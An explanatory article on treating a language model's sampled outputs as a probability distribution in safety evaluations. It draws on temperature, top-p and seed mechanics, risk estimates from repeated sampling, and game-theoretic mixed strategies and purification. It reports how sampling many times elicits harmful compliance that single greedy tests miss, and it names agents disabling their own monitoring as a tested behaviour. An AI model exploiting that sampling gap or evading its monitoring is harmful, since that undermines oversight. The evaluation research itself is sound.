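# Treating sampled model behaviour as a distribution in safety evaluations

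## How a model's answer is sampled and what a safety test records

A large language model is a computer program that extends text. Given a prompt, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and software called the sampler then usually picks one at random, in proportion to those likelihoods. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, as do agents, which are language models that a developer has connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Because of the random picks, a model can refuse a prompt on one occasion and respond to the same prompt with harmful instructions on the next.

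Developers and outside researchers use safety evaluations to look for harmful behaviour in a model, such as helping with a weapon or, in an agent, trying to switch off its own monitoring. A tester who collects one answer per prompt learns only what the model did that time. Treating the behaviour as a distribution means asking how often it would occur if the tester gave the same prompt many times. That frequency is a probability, which can be estimated with statistics. Game theory can help interpret it as a description of the model's conduct, because the field already has a vocabulary for players who choose at random.

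### From text to a drawn token

Models read and write tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says an English token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens. A 300-word answer is therefore about 400 tokens, each sampled in a separate draw.

For one draw, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Scores can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Temperature, written T, enters as a number that divides every score beforehand. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the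 usual form, which in slightly simpler notation is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature widens the gaps and sharpens the distribution, and a higher one flattens it.

Suppose a model has only two possible continuations to a harmful request, refuse and comply, and the score for refusing is higher by 5. The chance of complying is then 1 / (1 + exp(5 / T)), where T is the temperature. At temperature 1 that is 1 / (1 + 148.4), or about 0.67%. Temperature 0.5 doubles the effective gap to 10, and the chance falls to about 0.0045%.

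| Temperature | Effective gap | Chance of complying | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 13 draws |
| 1 | 5 | 0.67% | 149 draws |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 draws |
| Greedy decoding | none | 0 | never |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. Real answers involve hundreds of draws among thousands of tokens and may not follow such a clean curve, so the effect of temperature on actual safety tests has to be measured.

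Greedy decoding, in the last row, means always taking the most probable token. It is usually called "temperature 0", although the formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) treats greedy decoding as top-k sampling with k = 1, where top-k sampling draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens. A greedy answer shows which token was most probable, but not by how much. With the scores above, greedy decoding would refuse every time. If complying were only slightly more probable than refusing, greedy decoding would comply every time, although a sampled model would comply in only about half of its answers.

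One reason to sample at random is that searching for the most probable text can produce repetition. Holtzman and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation by keeping several candidates at each step, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Text sampled from the full distribution became incoherent, which they attributed to the distribution's tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together have substantial probability.

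Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now better known as top-p. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a chosen threshold, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This can eliminate rare behaviour. In the example at temperature 1, refusing has a probability of 99.33%. A threshold of 0.99 keeps only the refusal, so the chance of complying drops from 0.67% to zero, while a threshold of 0.995 keeps both options and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

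After the sampler draws a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. This repeats until the sampler draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, so an early token can strongly affect what follows. Suppose 2% of answers open with "Sure" and 98% with "Sorry", and half of the first group and 0.1% of the second contain harmful content. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, and about nine tenths of that comes from answers that open with "Sure". When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, those tokens are sampled too. For an agent, the text also includes the results of its tool calls.

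### Seeds and the settings a tester can reach

The sampler's random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. One way to draw a token is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and see where the next number lands. In the example at temperature 1, refusing covers the stretch from 0 to 0.9933 and complying covers the rest, so 0.42 yields a refusal and 0.997 yields compliance. Fixing the seed fixes these numbers and, in principle, the answer, but it doesn't change the probabilities. On a perfectly repeatable system, a tester who runs a prompt a hundred times with the same seed gets the same answer every time, which amounts to a single sample.

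Commercial services are less repeatable than that. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference offers only a "best effort" at repeating an answer when a user fixes the seed, and it now marks the seed setting as deprecated. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, three requests for a story, all with seed 42, return similar texts with different wording. An Anthropic migration guide says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models either.

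Companies have removed the controls from some newer models. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's interface has returned an error when a user sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud can set temperature only to 1.0 and top-p no lower than 0.99, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. OpenAI tells developers in its *Using GPT-6* guide to omit temperature and top-p whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers who use these interfaces therefore cannot request a greedy answer and have to work with draws from a distribution.

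### What one run records

A *scenario* is the fixed prompt or agent task that a tester repeats. The *configuration* is everything the tester holds constant between repetitions: the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the scaffold (the software that connects the model to the tools), the temperature and the other sampler settings. A *run* is one sampled answer to a prompt or, for an agent, one trajectory from the start of the task to its end. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a run shows the behaviour in question. These names vary across the field. For example, Anthropic uses "task", "trial" and "grader" for scenario, run and judge in its engineering guidance on agent evaluations.

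Many judges return a score, so evaluators have to choose the score at which an answer counts as a yes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model that grades answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for harmfulness, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. That threshold is part of what "harmful" means in their results, because lowering it to 0.5 could only have raised the harmful rate for the same answers.

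A run scored as pass or fail records only whether that one output showed the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast this binary result with the probability behind it, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that misbehaves 40% of the time on a scenario will pass a single-run test 60% of the time, and that pass looks the same as one on a scenario where the rate is one in a million. Yet safety benchmarks typically take one response per prompt under fixed settings, often at temperature 0, and then summarise across prompts, according to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026).

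Angell and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on five openly available models that had been through safety training. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts, without any jailbreak (a wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B swapped places in the ranking once the number of samples per request passed 1,000.

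These figures need some care because the comparison changes both the decoding rule and the number of answers, although the share also kept climbing as samples were added at temperature 1. The exact percentages also depend on the judge's accuracy at very low rates. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through those errors alone, mark about 63% of entirely safe requests at least once. Judge mistakes seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, given how far apart the models ended up.

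### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The *per-scenario rate* is the probability that one run on a given scenario, in a given configuration, shows the behaviour:

p(x) = P(the judge flags an output drawn for x)

where x is the scenario. Angell and colleagues call this the query risk, and Jones and colleagues the elicitation probability. It belongs to the configuration as much as to the model: the 0.67% and the 0.0045% in the earlier example are two rates for one model on one scenario. It also includes the judge's mistakes, since it counts what the judge flags.

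The *average rate* is the mean of the per-scenario rates over a stated set of scenarios. Models that behave very differently can have the same average rate. For example, over 100 scenarios, model A might misbehave 1% of the time on each, while model B misbehaves every time on one and never on the other 99. Both have an average rate of 1%, but a developer could patch B by dealing with a single prompt, and a user who found that prompt could exploit B at will.

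The third quantity is the *chance of at least one failure* in n runs. If the rate on a scenario is p, a run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p fixed at 0.67%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 6.5% in 10 runs, 49% in 100 and 99.9% in 1,000. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is likewise the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of answers that were harmful.

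When each run uses a different scenario, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If each of the 100 scenarios above is run once, model A has a 63% chance of at least one failure and model B is certain to fail once, even though their average failure rates are the same.

If a behaviour occurs once in a million runs on average, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If people then use the model a million times a day and the rate stays the same, the expected number of cases is one a day. Angell and colleagues use the same figures, but their footnote treats the expected number as the chance of at least one case. That chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, for a single day and 99.9% for a week.

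A million uses a day is a small deployment by current standards. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts with billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 cases daily. This calculation holds only if one in a million is the average rate across the prompts people actually send. A rate measured on a single alarming test prompt applies only to the people who send that prompt, so estimating the average rate from it requires a forecast.

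## Mixed strategies and purification in game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. A goalkeeper facing a penalty, or a tax office deciding whom to audit, has reason to be unpredictable, so game theorists need to describe players who choose at random. They do this in two ways, which differ in when the random draw happens.

### Plans and lotteries

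Suppose a player chooses Left or Right on Monday and again on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers what she did on Monday. She can face three situations: Monday, Tuesday after Left, and Tuesday after Right. A *pure strategy* fixes one action for each situation, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. When a player cannot tell two situations apart, game theorists put them in the same *information set*, and a pure strategy must assign the same action to both.

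A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over complete plans. The player draws one of the eight plans before Monday and follows it to the end. A *behaviour strategy* is a separate lottery at each information set, so she draws on Monday and again on Tuesday, with Tuesday's odds possibly depending on what she did on Monday.

A pure strategy must include instructions even for situations that the strategy itself rules out. For example, a plan that begins with Left on Monday must still include an instruction for Tuesday after Right. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that theorists do not really use the word "strategy" to mean only a plan of action. In his view, an equilibrium strategy also describes the considerations that make the plan a good one. That would explain the instruction for Tuesday, since going Left may be sensible only because of what would have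 followed Right.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two ways of randomising are equivalent when players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did. For every mixed strategy, some behaviour strategy gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do, and vice versa. In each situation, the matching behaviour strategy chooses each action as often as the plans that could have led there choose it. For example, if the player draws "always Left" or "always Right" with equal chances, the matching behaviour strategy chooses Left or Right with equal chances on Monday and repeats that choice on Tuesday. In the other direction, the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its separate actions.

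*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines perfect recall formally: two situations may share an information set only if the player met the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to each. Suppose the player above forgets Monday's choice, so that she has a single lottery for Tuesday whatever she did before. A mixed strategy can still produce Left-Left half the time and Right-Right the other half, because she draws the whole plan at once. No behaviour strategy can do this; two fair lotteries, for instance, produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time.

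### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also favour behaviour strategies. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

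Both exits therefore belong to one information set, and he has only two pure strategies: always exit, which earns 0, and always continue, which earns 1. With a mixed strategy, he chooses one of these at random in the bar, so he earns at most 1. He never gets home, because that requires continuing once and then exiting.

A behaviour strategy lets him draw afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability q each time, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so his expected payoff is

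4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

Tossing a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is q = 2/3, which gives 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. He then gets home on two trips in nine, often enough to make this better than always ending up at the motel.

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what the driver would choose on reaching an exit. Over many trips with q = 2/3, he visits the first exit three times for every two visits to the second, so on reaching an exit he should put the chance that it is the first at 0.6. If he uses that belief to recalculate the best q for the rest of the trip, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned only what he expected to learn and his preferences are the same.

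Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. On their account, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take what he does at the other exit as given. Exiting now earns 4 if this is the second exit, which has probability 0.4, so it earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing now earns 1 if this is the second exit. If this is the first, he will continue at the next with probability 2/3, so continuing now earns 2 on average. Overall, continuing earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

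In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their answer to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein accepted that most of the proposed frameworks lead back to exiting with probability 1/3. They saw no compelling reason to treat any one framework as the only correct reading, and they noted that a different assumption about what the driver controls leads to exiting with probability 5/9. The dispute concerns how the driver should reason on the road. It doesn't affect the comparison made in the bar, where the best expected payoff is 4/3 with a fresh lottery at each exit and 1 with a lottery over plans.

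Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition absentmindedness, which means failing to distinguish two points on the same path. They reproduce a 1957 result of John Isbell's that without absentmindedness, some pure strategy always does at least as well as any behaviour strategy. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, thinks the condition is common because every real agent has limited memory. In one of Icard's examples, a motorist will meet 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance that a police officer is watching and will impose a fine of 20 for not stopping. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. A motorist who remembers earlier signs does best by stopping 32 times and skipping three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A motorist with no memory of earlier signs cannot follow that plan, because they cannot count how many they have skipped. For them, stopping every time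 costs 28.1 and skipping every time costs 71 on average, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4.

### The puzzle of the mixed equilibrium

Once a second player enters, randomising raises a different difficulty. In the children's game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, and one of them wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Here is a lopsided version, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

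| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row prefers Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and Column prefers the other two cells. No pair of pure strategies is stable. From Top-Left, Column would switch to Right, then Row to Bottom, then Column to Left, then Row back to Top.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. If Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, and Bottom earns Row q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. These are equal when q = 1/4. Left earns Column p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, and Right earns Column 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. These are equal when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays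 Left a quarter of the time. Row earns 1.75 on average and Column earns 1.5.

Row's probability of one half depends only on Column's payoffs. If Row's prize at Top-Left rises from 4 to 9, Row still plays Top half the time, but Column now plays Left one time in nine instead of one in four. Row also has no incentive to play Top exactly half the time. With the original payoffs, Column plays Left a quarter of the time, so Top, Bottom and every mix of the two earn Row 1.75. As Zollman (2020) puts it in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, a player who knows that the others are playing their part of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play her own.

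The problem is general, because the expected payoff of a lottery is an average of the payoffs of its parts and cannot exceed the best of them. Randomising is therefore acceptable only when the options tie. If Row believed that Column plays Left 26% of the time instead of 25%, Top would earn 1.78 and Bottom 1.74, and Row should play Top every time. A mixed-strategy equilibrium thus requires each player to choose precise odds solely to keep the opponent indifferent, though neither player has that aim.

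### What a mixed strategy could mean

Taken at face value, a mixed strategy is a deliberate lottery. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, mention bluffing in poker and random tax audits as real examples, but object that such players usually randomise to influence others, a motive missing from the equilibrium concept. A tax office wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is far from indifferent between audit rates.

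The strongest case for deliberate mixing is in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In ordinary matching pennies for equal stakes, a player who flips a fair coin expects to break even however clever the opponent is. Zollman recounts how the poker professional Annie Duke found that Erik Seidel adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his, so she switched to a strategy that limited her worst-case loss, and beat him. This protection doesn't carry over to the lopsided game. If Row plays Top half the time and Column always plays Right, Row earns only 1.5. To guarantee 1.75, Row must play Top with probability 1/4, which differs from the equilibrium odds.

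A mixed strategy can also describe a population whose members each follow a fixed plan. In this reading, one Row and one Column are drawn at random from two large populations to play the game, and the equilibrium probability of 1/2 means that half of the Rows always play Top. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that this reading suits animals and even flowers, which inherit their behaviour. It needs some account of the evolutionary forces that hold the population at those proportions.

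On another reading, each player acts on private information that the theorist has left out of the model, such as a mood, and only looks random from outside. Osborne and Rubinstein object that people usually give reasons for their choices and would be surprised to learn that those choices depend on something irrelevant. They also argue that such behaviour is fragile. If a manager's pricing depends on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs changes how often he cuts prices, and his competitors will respond. Finally, they point out that economists who use mixed equilibria rarely name the hidden variables.

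In the remaining interpretation, Row picks one definite action, and "Top with probability 1/2" describes what everyone else believes Row will do. Equilibrium is then a condition on beliefs, requiring each action that others think a player might take to be a best response to that player's own beliefs. Zollman calls this interpretation close to a consensus among game theorists who study players' knowledge and beliefs. Its drawback, according to Osborne and Rubinstein, is that it predicts very little. In the lopsided game, Top and Bottom are both best responses, so the theory allows either and doesn't predict how often Row will play each.

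### Harsanyi's purification

Hidden information can do more than this list suggests, as early work on poker hinted. Zollman works through a simplified version of a game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1. The responder's card is a number y between 0 and 1, and both players can see it. The bettor's card is hidden from the responder and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The bettor may bet $2, and the responder then calls or folds. The bettor should always bet with a winning card. When y is at least 1/3, the bettor should also bluff with a fraction (1 − y)/(2y) of the losing cards, which is one third when y is 0.6.

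The bettor could roll a die to decide when to bluff, or she could bluff whenever her card is below 0.2, which is one third of the losing range from 0 to 0.6. The responder cannot tell the difference because he never sees the card before deciding. Game theorists use the term *purification* for replacing a lottery with a pure strategy that depends on something the opponent cannot see.

In 1973 John Harsanyi applied the idea to games without cards. He reasoned that a table of payoffs is only an approximation, because every player has small private inclinations at the time of play. In the lopsided game, let Row receive a bonus a for playing Top and Column a bonus b for playing Left. The bonuses are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and e, where e is small. Each player sees only her own bonus.

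Row now compares 1 + 3q + a for Top with 2 − q for Bottom, and so plays Top when

a ≥ 1 − 4q

Column compares 2 − p + b for Left with 1 + p for Right, and plays Left when

b ≥ 2p − 1

These are cut-off rules. Neither player randomises, but someone who cannot see the bonuses observes frequencies. Since a is uniform between 0 and e, the chance that it reaches the cut-off is p = 1 − (1 − 4q)/e. In the same way, q = 1 − (2p − 1)/e. Solving the two equations together gives

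p = (4 + 3e + e²) / (8 + e²)

q = (2 − e + e²) / (8 + e²)

| Largest bonus e | Row's cut-off | Frequency of Top | Column's cut-off | Frequency of Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.697 | 0.394 | 0.212 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.538 | 0.076 | 0.238 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.504 | 0.0075 | 0.249 |
| Limit as e shrinks to 0 | | 0.5 | | 0.25 |

As the bonuses shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium of the original game. If e = 0.1 and Row's bonus is 0.06, for example, she strictly prefers Top, by about 0.014. She is indifferent only if her bonus is exactly at the cut-off, which has probability zero. This resolves the puzzle about motive, because almost every player has a definite reason for her choice, and the equilibrium frequencies arise without anyone trying to produce them.

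The cut-offs also show why the opponent's payoffs determine a player's odds. Row's cut-off, 1 − 4q, must lie between 0 and e. Otherwise Row would always play Top or always play Bottom, Column would have a single best reply, and Row would want to switch. This confines q to between (1 − e)/4 and 1/4. The same argument for Column confines p to between 1/2 and (1 + e)/2. Any smooth distribution of bonuses over the same small range, not just a uniform one, leads to the same limit. This partly answers the objection about breakfast. If the price of eggs shifts the distribution of moods, and both players know it, the cut-offs move but the frequencies hardly change.

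Harsanyi's theorem applies to far more games than the one in this table. If an equilibrium meets a technical condition called regularity, then adding small independent shocks to the payoffs produces a game with a pure-strategy equilibrium whose observed frequencies are close to the original ones. The difference in frequencies can be made as small as desired by shrinking the shocks towards zero. Zollman points out that this result justifies describing players with mixed strategies, but also removes a reason for the players themselves to randomize.

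### Signals that do not affect payoffs, and lotteries that leak

In Harsanyi's purification, private information affects the players' payoffs. A simpler kind uses private information that doesn't affect payoffs. Let Row and Column each see a private random number between 0 and 1. Row plays Top when her number is below 0.5, and Column plays Left when his is below 0.25. Each player's number determines their action, and the frequencies match the equilibrium exactly.

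Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, proved that finite games in general have a pure-strategy equilibrium when each player has a signal of this sort. The signal must be *atomless*, meaning that no single value has positive probability, and it must be independent of what the other players observe and of their payoffs. The result explains why people who look random may not be randomising, but not why they choose each action with the probability they do. Row is still indifferent between her actions after seeing her number, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. If she had one of Harsanyi's bonuses, she would lose a little by acting against it.

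Both approaches need independence, and Radner and Rosenthal gave an example of how they can fail without it. Two people play ordinary matching pennies, each with a signal between 0 and 1, and all pairs in which the first player's signal is no larger than the second's are equally likely. A second player who sees 0.3 knows only that the first player's signal is somewhere between 0 and 0.3. In equilibrium, the second player must think Heads and Tails equally likely after almost every signal. The first player's "Heads" signals would therefore have to fill exactly half of the range from 0 to 0.3, half of the range from 0 to 0.31, and so on for almost every upper limit. No set of signals can do that, because each signal leads either to Heads or to Tails.

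A rule can still come close. If the first player alternates Heads and Tails in stripes 0.001 wide, the share of Heads is within half a percentage point of 50% for every upper limit above 0.1. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (Aumann, Katznelson and colleagues, 1983) proves more generally that, under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a pure strategy can replace any mixed strategy with almost no effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the others use. *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games* (Hosoya and Yu, 2021) extends this to players with uncountably many actions, such as a firm that can name any price. The replacement pure strategies still use only finitely many of those actions.

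None of these results needs players to randomise deliberately. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) restores some deliberate randomising. In its model, each player has a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out her mixed strategy before she has drawn an action from it.

The lopsided game shows why this gives a player a motive to mix. If Column learns that Row will certainly play Top, he plays Right, and if he learns that she will certainly play Bottom, he plays Left. Row earns 1 in both cases. But if he learns that she will play Top with probability 0.49, Left is slightly better for him, and Row earns 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.47. So if Row fears a leak, she does strictly better with a lottery than with either pure action. Reny and Robson show that in almost all two-person games this model can approximate any regular equilibrium, with almost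 every type of player strictly optimising. They interpret a player's equilibrium mixture as partly real randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which lottery the player is using.

### Where purification fails

An equilibrium is regular, roughly, if it shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly. If one picks the numbers in a payoff table at random, all of the game's equilibria are regular with probability one. This result doesn't carry over to games with several moves, because many plans in such a game lead to the same ending, which gives its table many exact ties that a random table would not have.

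In 1998 V. Bhaskar gave an economic example of a mixed equilibrium that small payoff shocks destroy instead of purifying. In each period a young person has two units of food and may give one to an old person who has none. The young see only whether the previous generation gave. In one equilibrium they give if their predecessors did, and randomise if their predecessors did not. Suppose each young person's payoffs also include a small amount of altruism that only she knows. What she gains by giving then depends on her altruism and on how the next generation will respond to her, and neither depends on what her predecessor did. If she strictly prefers one action, she must therefore take it whatever she saw, so the conditional generosity that supported the equilibrium disappears.

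Dominated strategies cause trouble too. One action *weakly dominates* another if it is never worse and is sometimes better. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Down-Right is an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone, and it gives both a higher payoff than the other pure equilibrium, Up-Left. But Up weakly dominates Down, and Left weakly dominates Right. Suppose small private shocks to the payoffs favour Up and Down equally often. Row then plays Up at least half the time, because without the shock Up is never worse than Down. Left is therefore better than Right for Column by at least half a point, which a small shock can't outweigh. So Column plays Left, Row plays Up in response, and the players end at Up-Left however small the shocks are. They reach Down-Right only if the shocks are specially chosen, for example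 to always favour Down and Right.

### The trembling hand

In 1975, Reinhard Selten ruled out equilibria like Down-Right in a different way, by supposing that players sometimes take an action by mistake, as if their hand trembled. If Column means to play Right but plays Left 1% of the time, Up earns Row 1.99 and Down earns 1.98, so Row should abandon Down. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each player's strategy remains a best response along some sequence of mistakes that keeps every action possible while the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. Up-Left is trembling-hand perfect, and so is any equilibrium in which every action already has positive probability, such as the one in the lopsided matching-pennies game.

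A tremble can produce the same observed frequency as a mixed strategy, but it may be a mistake, and its probability comes from outside the player's reasoning. In a mixed equilibrium, every action the player uses is a best response. When a game has several moves, the theorist must also decide whether a player trembles once, in choosing a whole plan, or separately at each move. The two assumptions can select different equilibria.

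How an opponent should interpret a surprising move depends on whether surprises come from accidental slips or unusual payoffs. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. Reasoning backwards from the last move, each player should stop at the first opportunity. If the opening player passes, and slips at different moves are independent, the opponent should treat the pass as an accident and expect her to stop next time. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) replaces the slips with Harsanyi's private shocks to the payoffs at every possible ending of the game. A player with unusual payoffs then passes on purpose, and the same payoffs may lead her to pass again. Even when the shocks are independent and arbitrarily small, the opponent cannot conclude that she will probably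 stop at her next move.

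## What counts as the policy of a sampled model

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation it can meet. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The obvious policy of a sampled model is therefore a probability distribution over the next token for each possible text. But one can also move all the randomness into a hidden variable, so that once the variable's value is fixed, the model always produces the same next token after the same text.

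### Sampling as a contest between scores and noise

The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities, and the sampler then draws a token. A method known as the Gumbel-max trick produces the same draw in another way. The sampler gives every token its own random number, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and takes the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ

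Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and each gᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. The formula −ln(−ln u) turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into such a draw. For example, u = 0.5 gives 0.37 and u = 0.999 gives 6.91.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof that the token with the largest total follows the softmax probabilities exactly. One way to see why is to imagine that every token has an alarm clock that goes off after a random wait, at an average rate of exp(sᵢ / T). The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Taking minus the logarithm of each waiting time gives sᵢ / T + gᵢ, so the first clock to ring belongs to the token with the largest total. Multiplying every total by T doesn't change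 which is largest.

In the earlier example, refusing has a score of 5 and complying a score of 0. Suppose u is 0.2 for refusing and 0.999 for complying, which gives noise of −0.48 and 6.91. At temperature 1 the totals are 4.52 and 6.91, so the model complies. At temperature 0.5 the same noise is halved, so the totals are 4.76 and 3.45 and the model refuses. At temperature 1 the model complies only when the noise for complying exceeds the noise for refusing by more than 5, which happens in 0.67% of draws, as before.

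All the randomness is now in the noise, so fixing a noise value for every token at every position determines the whole answer to any prompt, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out. Top-k and top-p sampling fit the same scheme, because they only limit which tokens can be chosen.

Researchers use the construction to ask what a model would have written if one thing had been different. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and mentions the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and replay the same noise, the answer continues in the same style, but about lavender. Reusing the seed isn't always enough, because a change in the number of tokens can pair the noise with the wrong positions, so they store the random-number generator's state at each token. *Gumbel Machine*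 (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It recovers noise that could have produced an existing text, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise.

The mathematics comes from these sources, but reading it as game theory is an inference. With the noise fixed, the model has one next token for every possible text, including texts it would never produce. A model plus a seed is therefore a complete plan, or pure strategy, and choosing the seed at random makes a mixed strategy. The seed acts as private information, most like Radner and Rosenthal's signals, which are independent of the payoffs. On commercial services, where a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output, the private information must also include whatever else varies between requests.

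### Why this is not Harsanyi's purification

The formula looks much like Harsanyi's set-up, in which a player adds a small private bonus to each payoff and picks the larger total. The two also share some history, as Ravfogel and colleagues trace their version to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled human choices as fixed values plus random fluctuations. But the analogy fails in several ways.

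In Harsanyi's game, a player who receives a bonus for Top is better off playing Top. The sampler's noise is not a payoff in this sense, because adding 6.91 to the score for complying doesn't make anyone better off when the model complies. The scores aren't payoffs either, just the numbers the trained model produces for that text.

Sampling also does not require indifference between the options. In the lopsided version of matching pennies, Row mixes Top and Bottom because both earn 1.75. A model with scores of 5 for refusing and 0 for complying is not indifferent, but it still complies about once in 149 draws. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore not evidence that the model is indifferent between refusing and complying.

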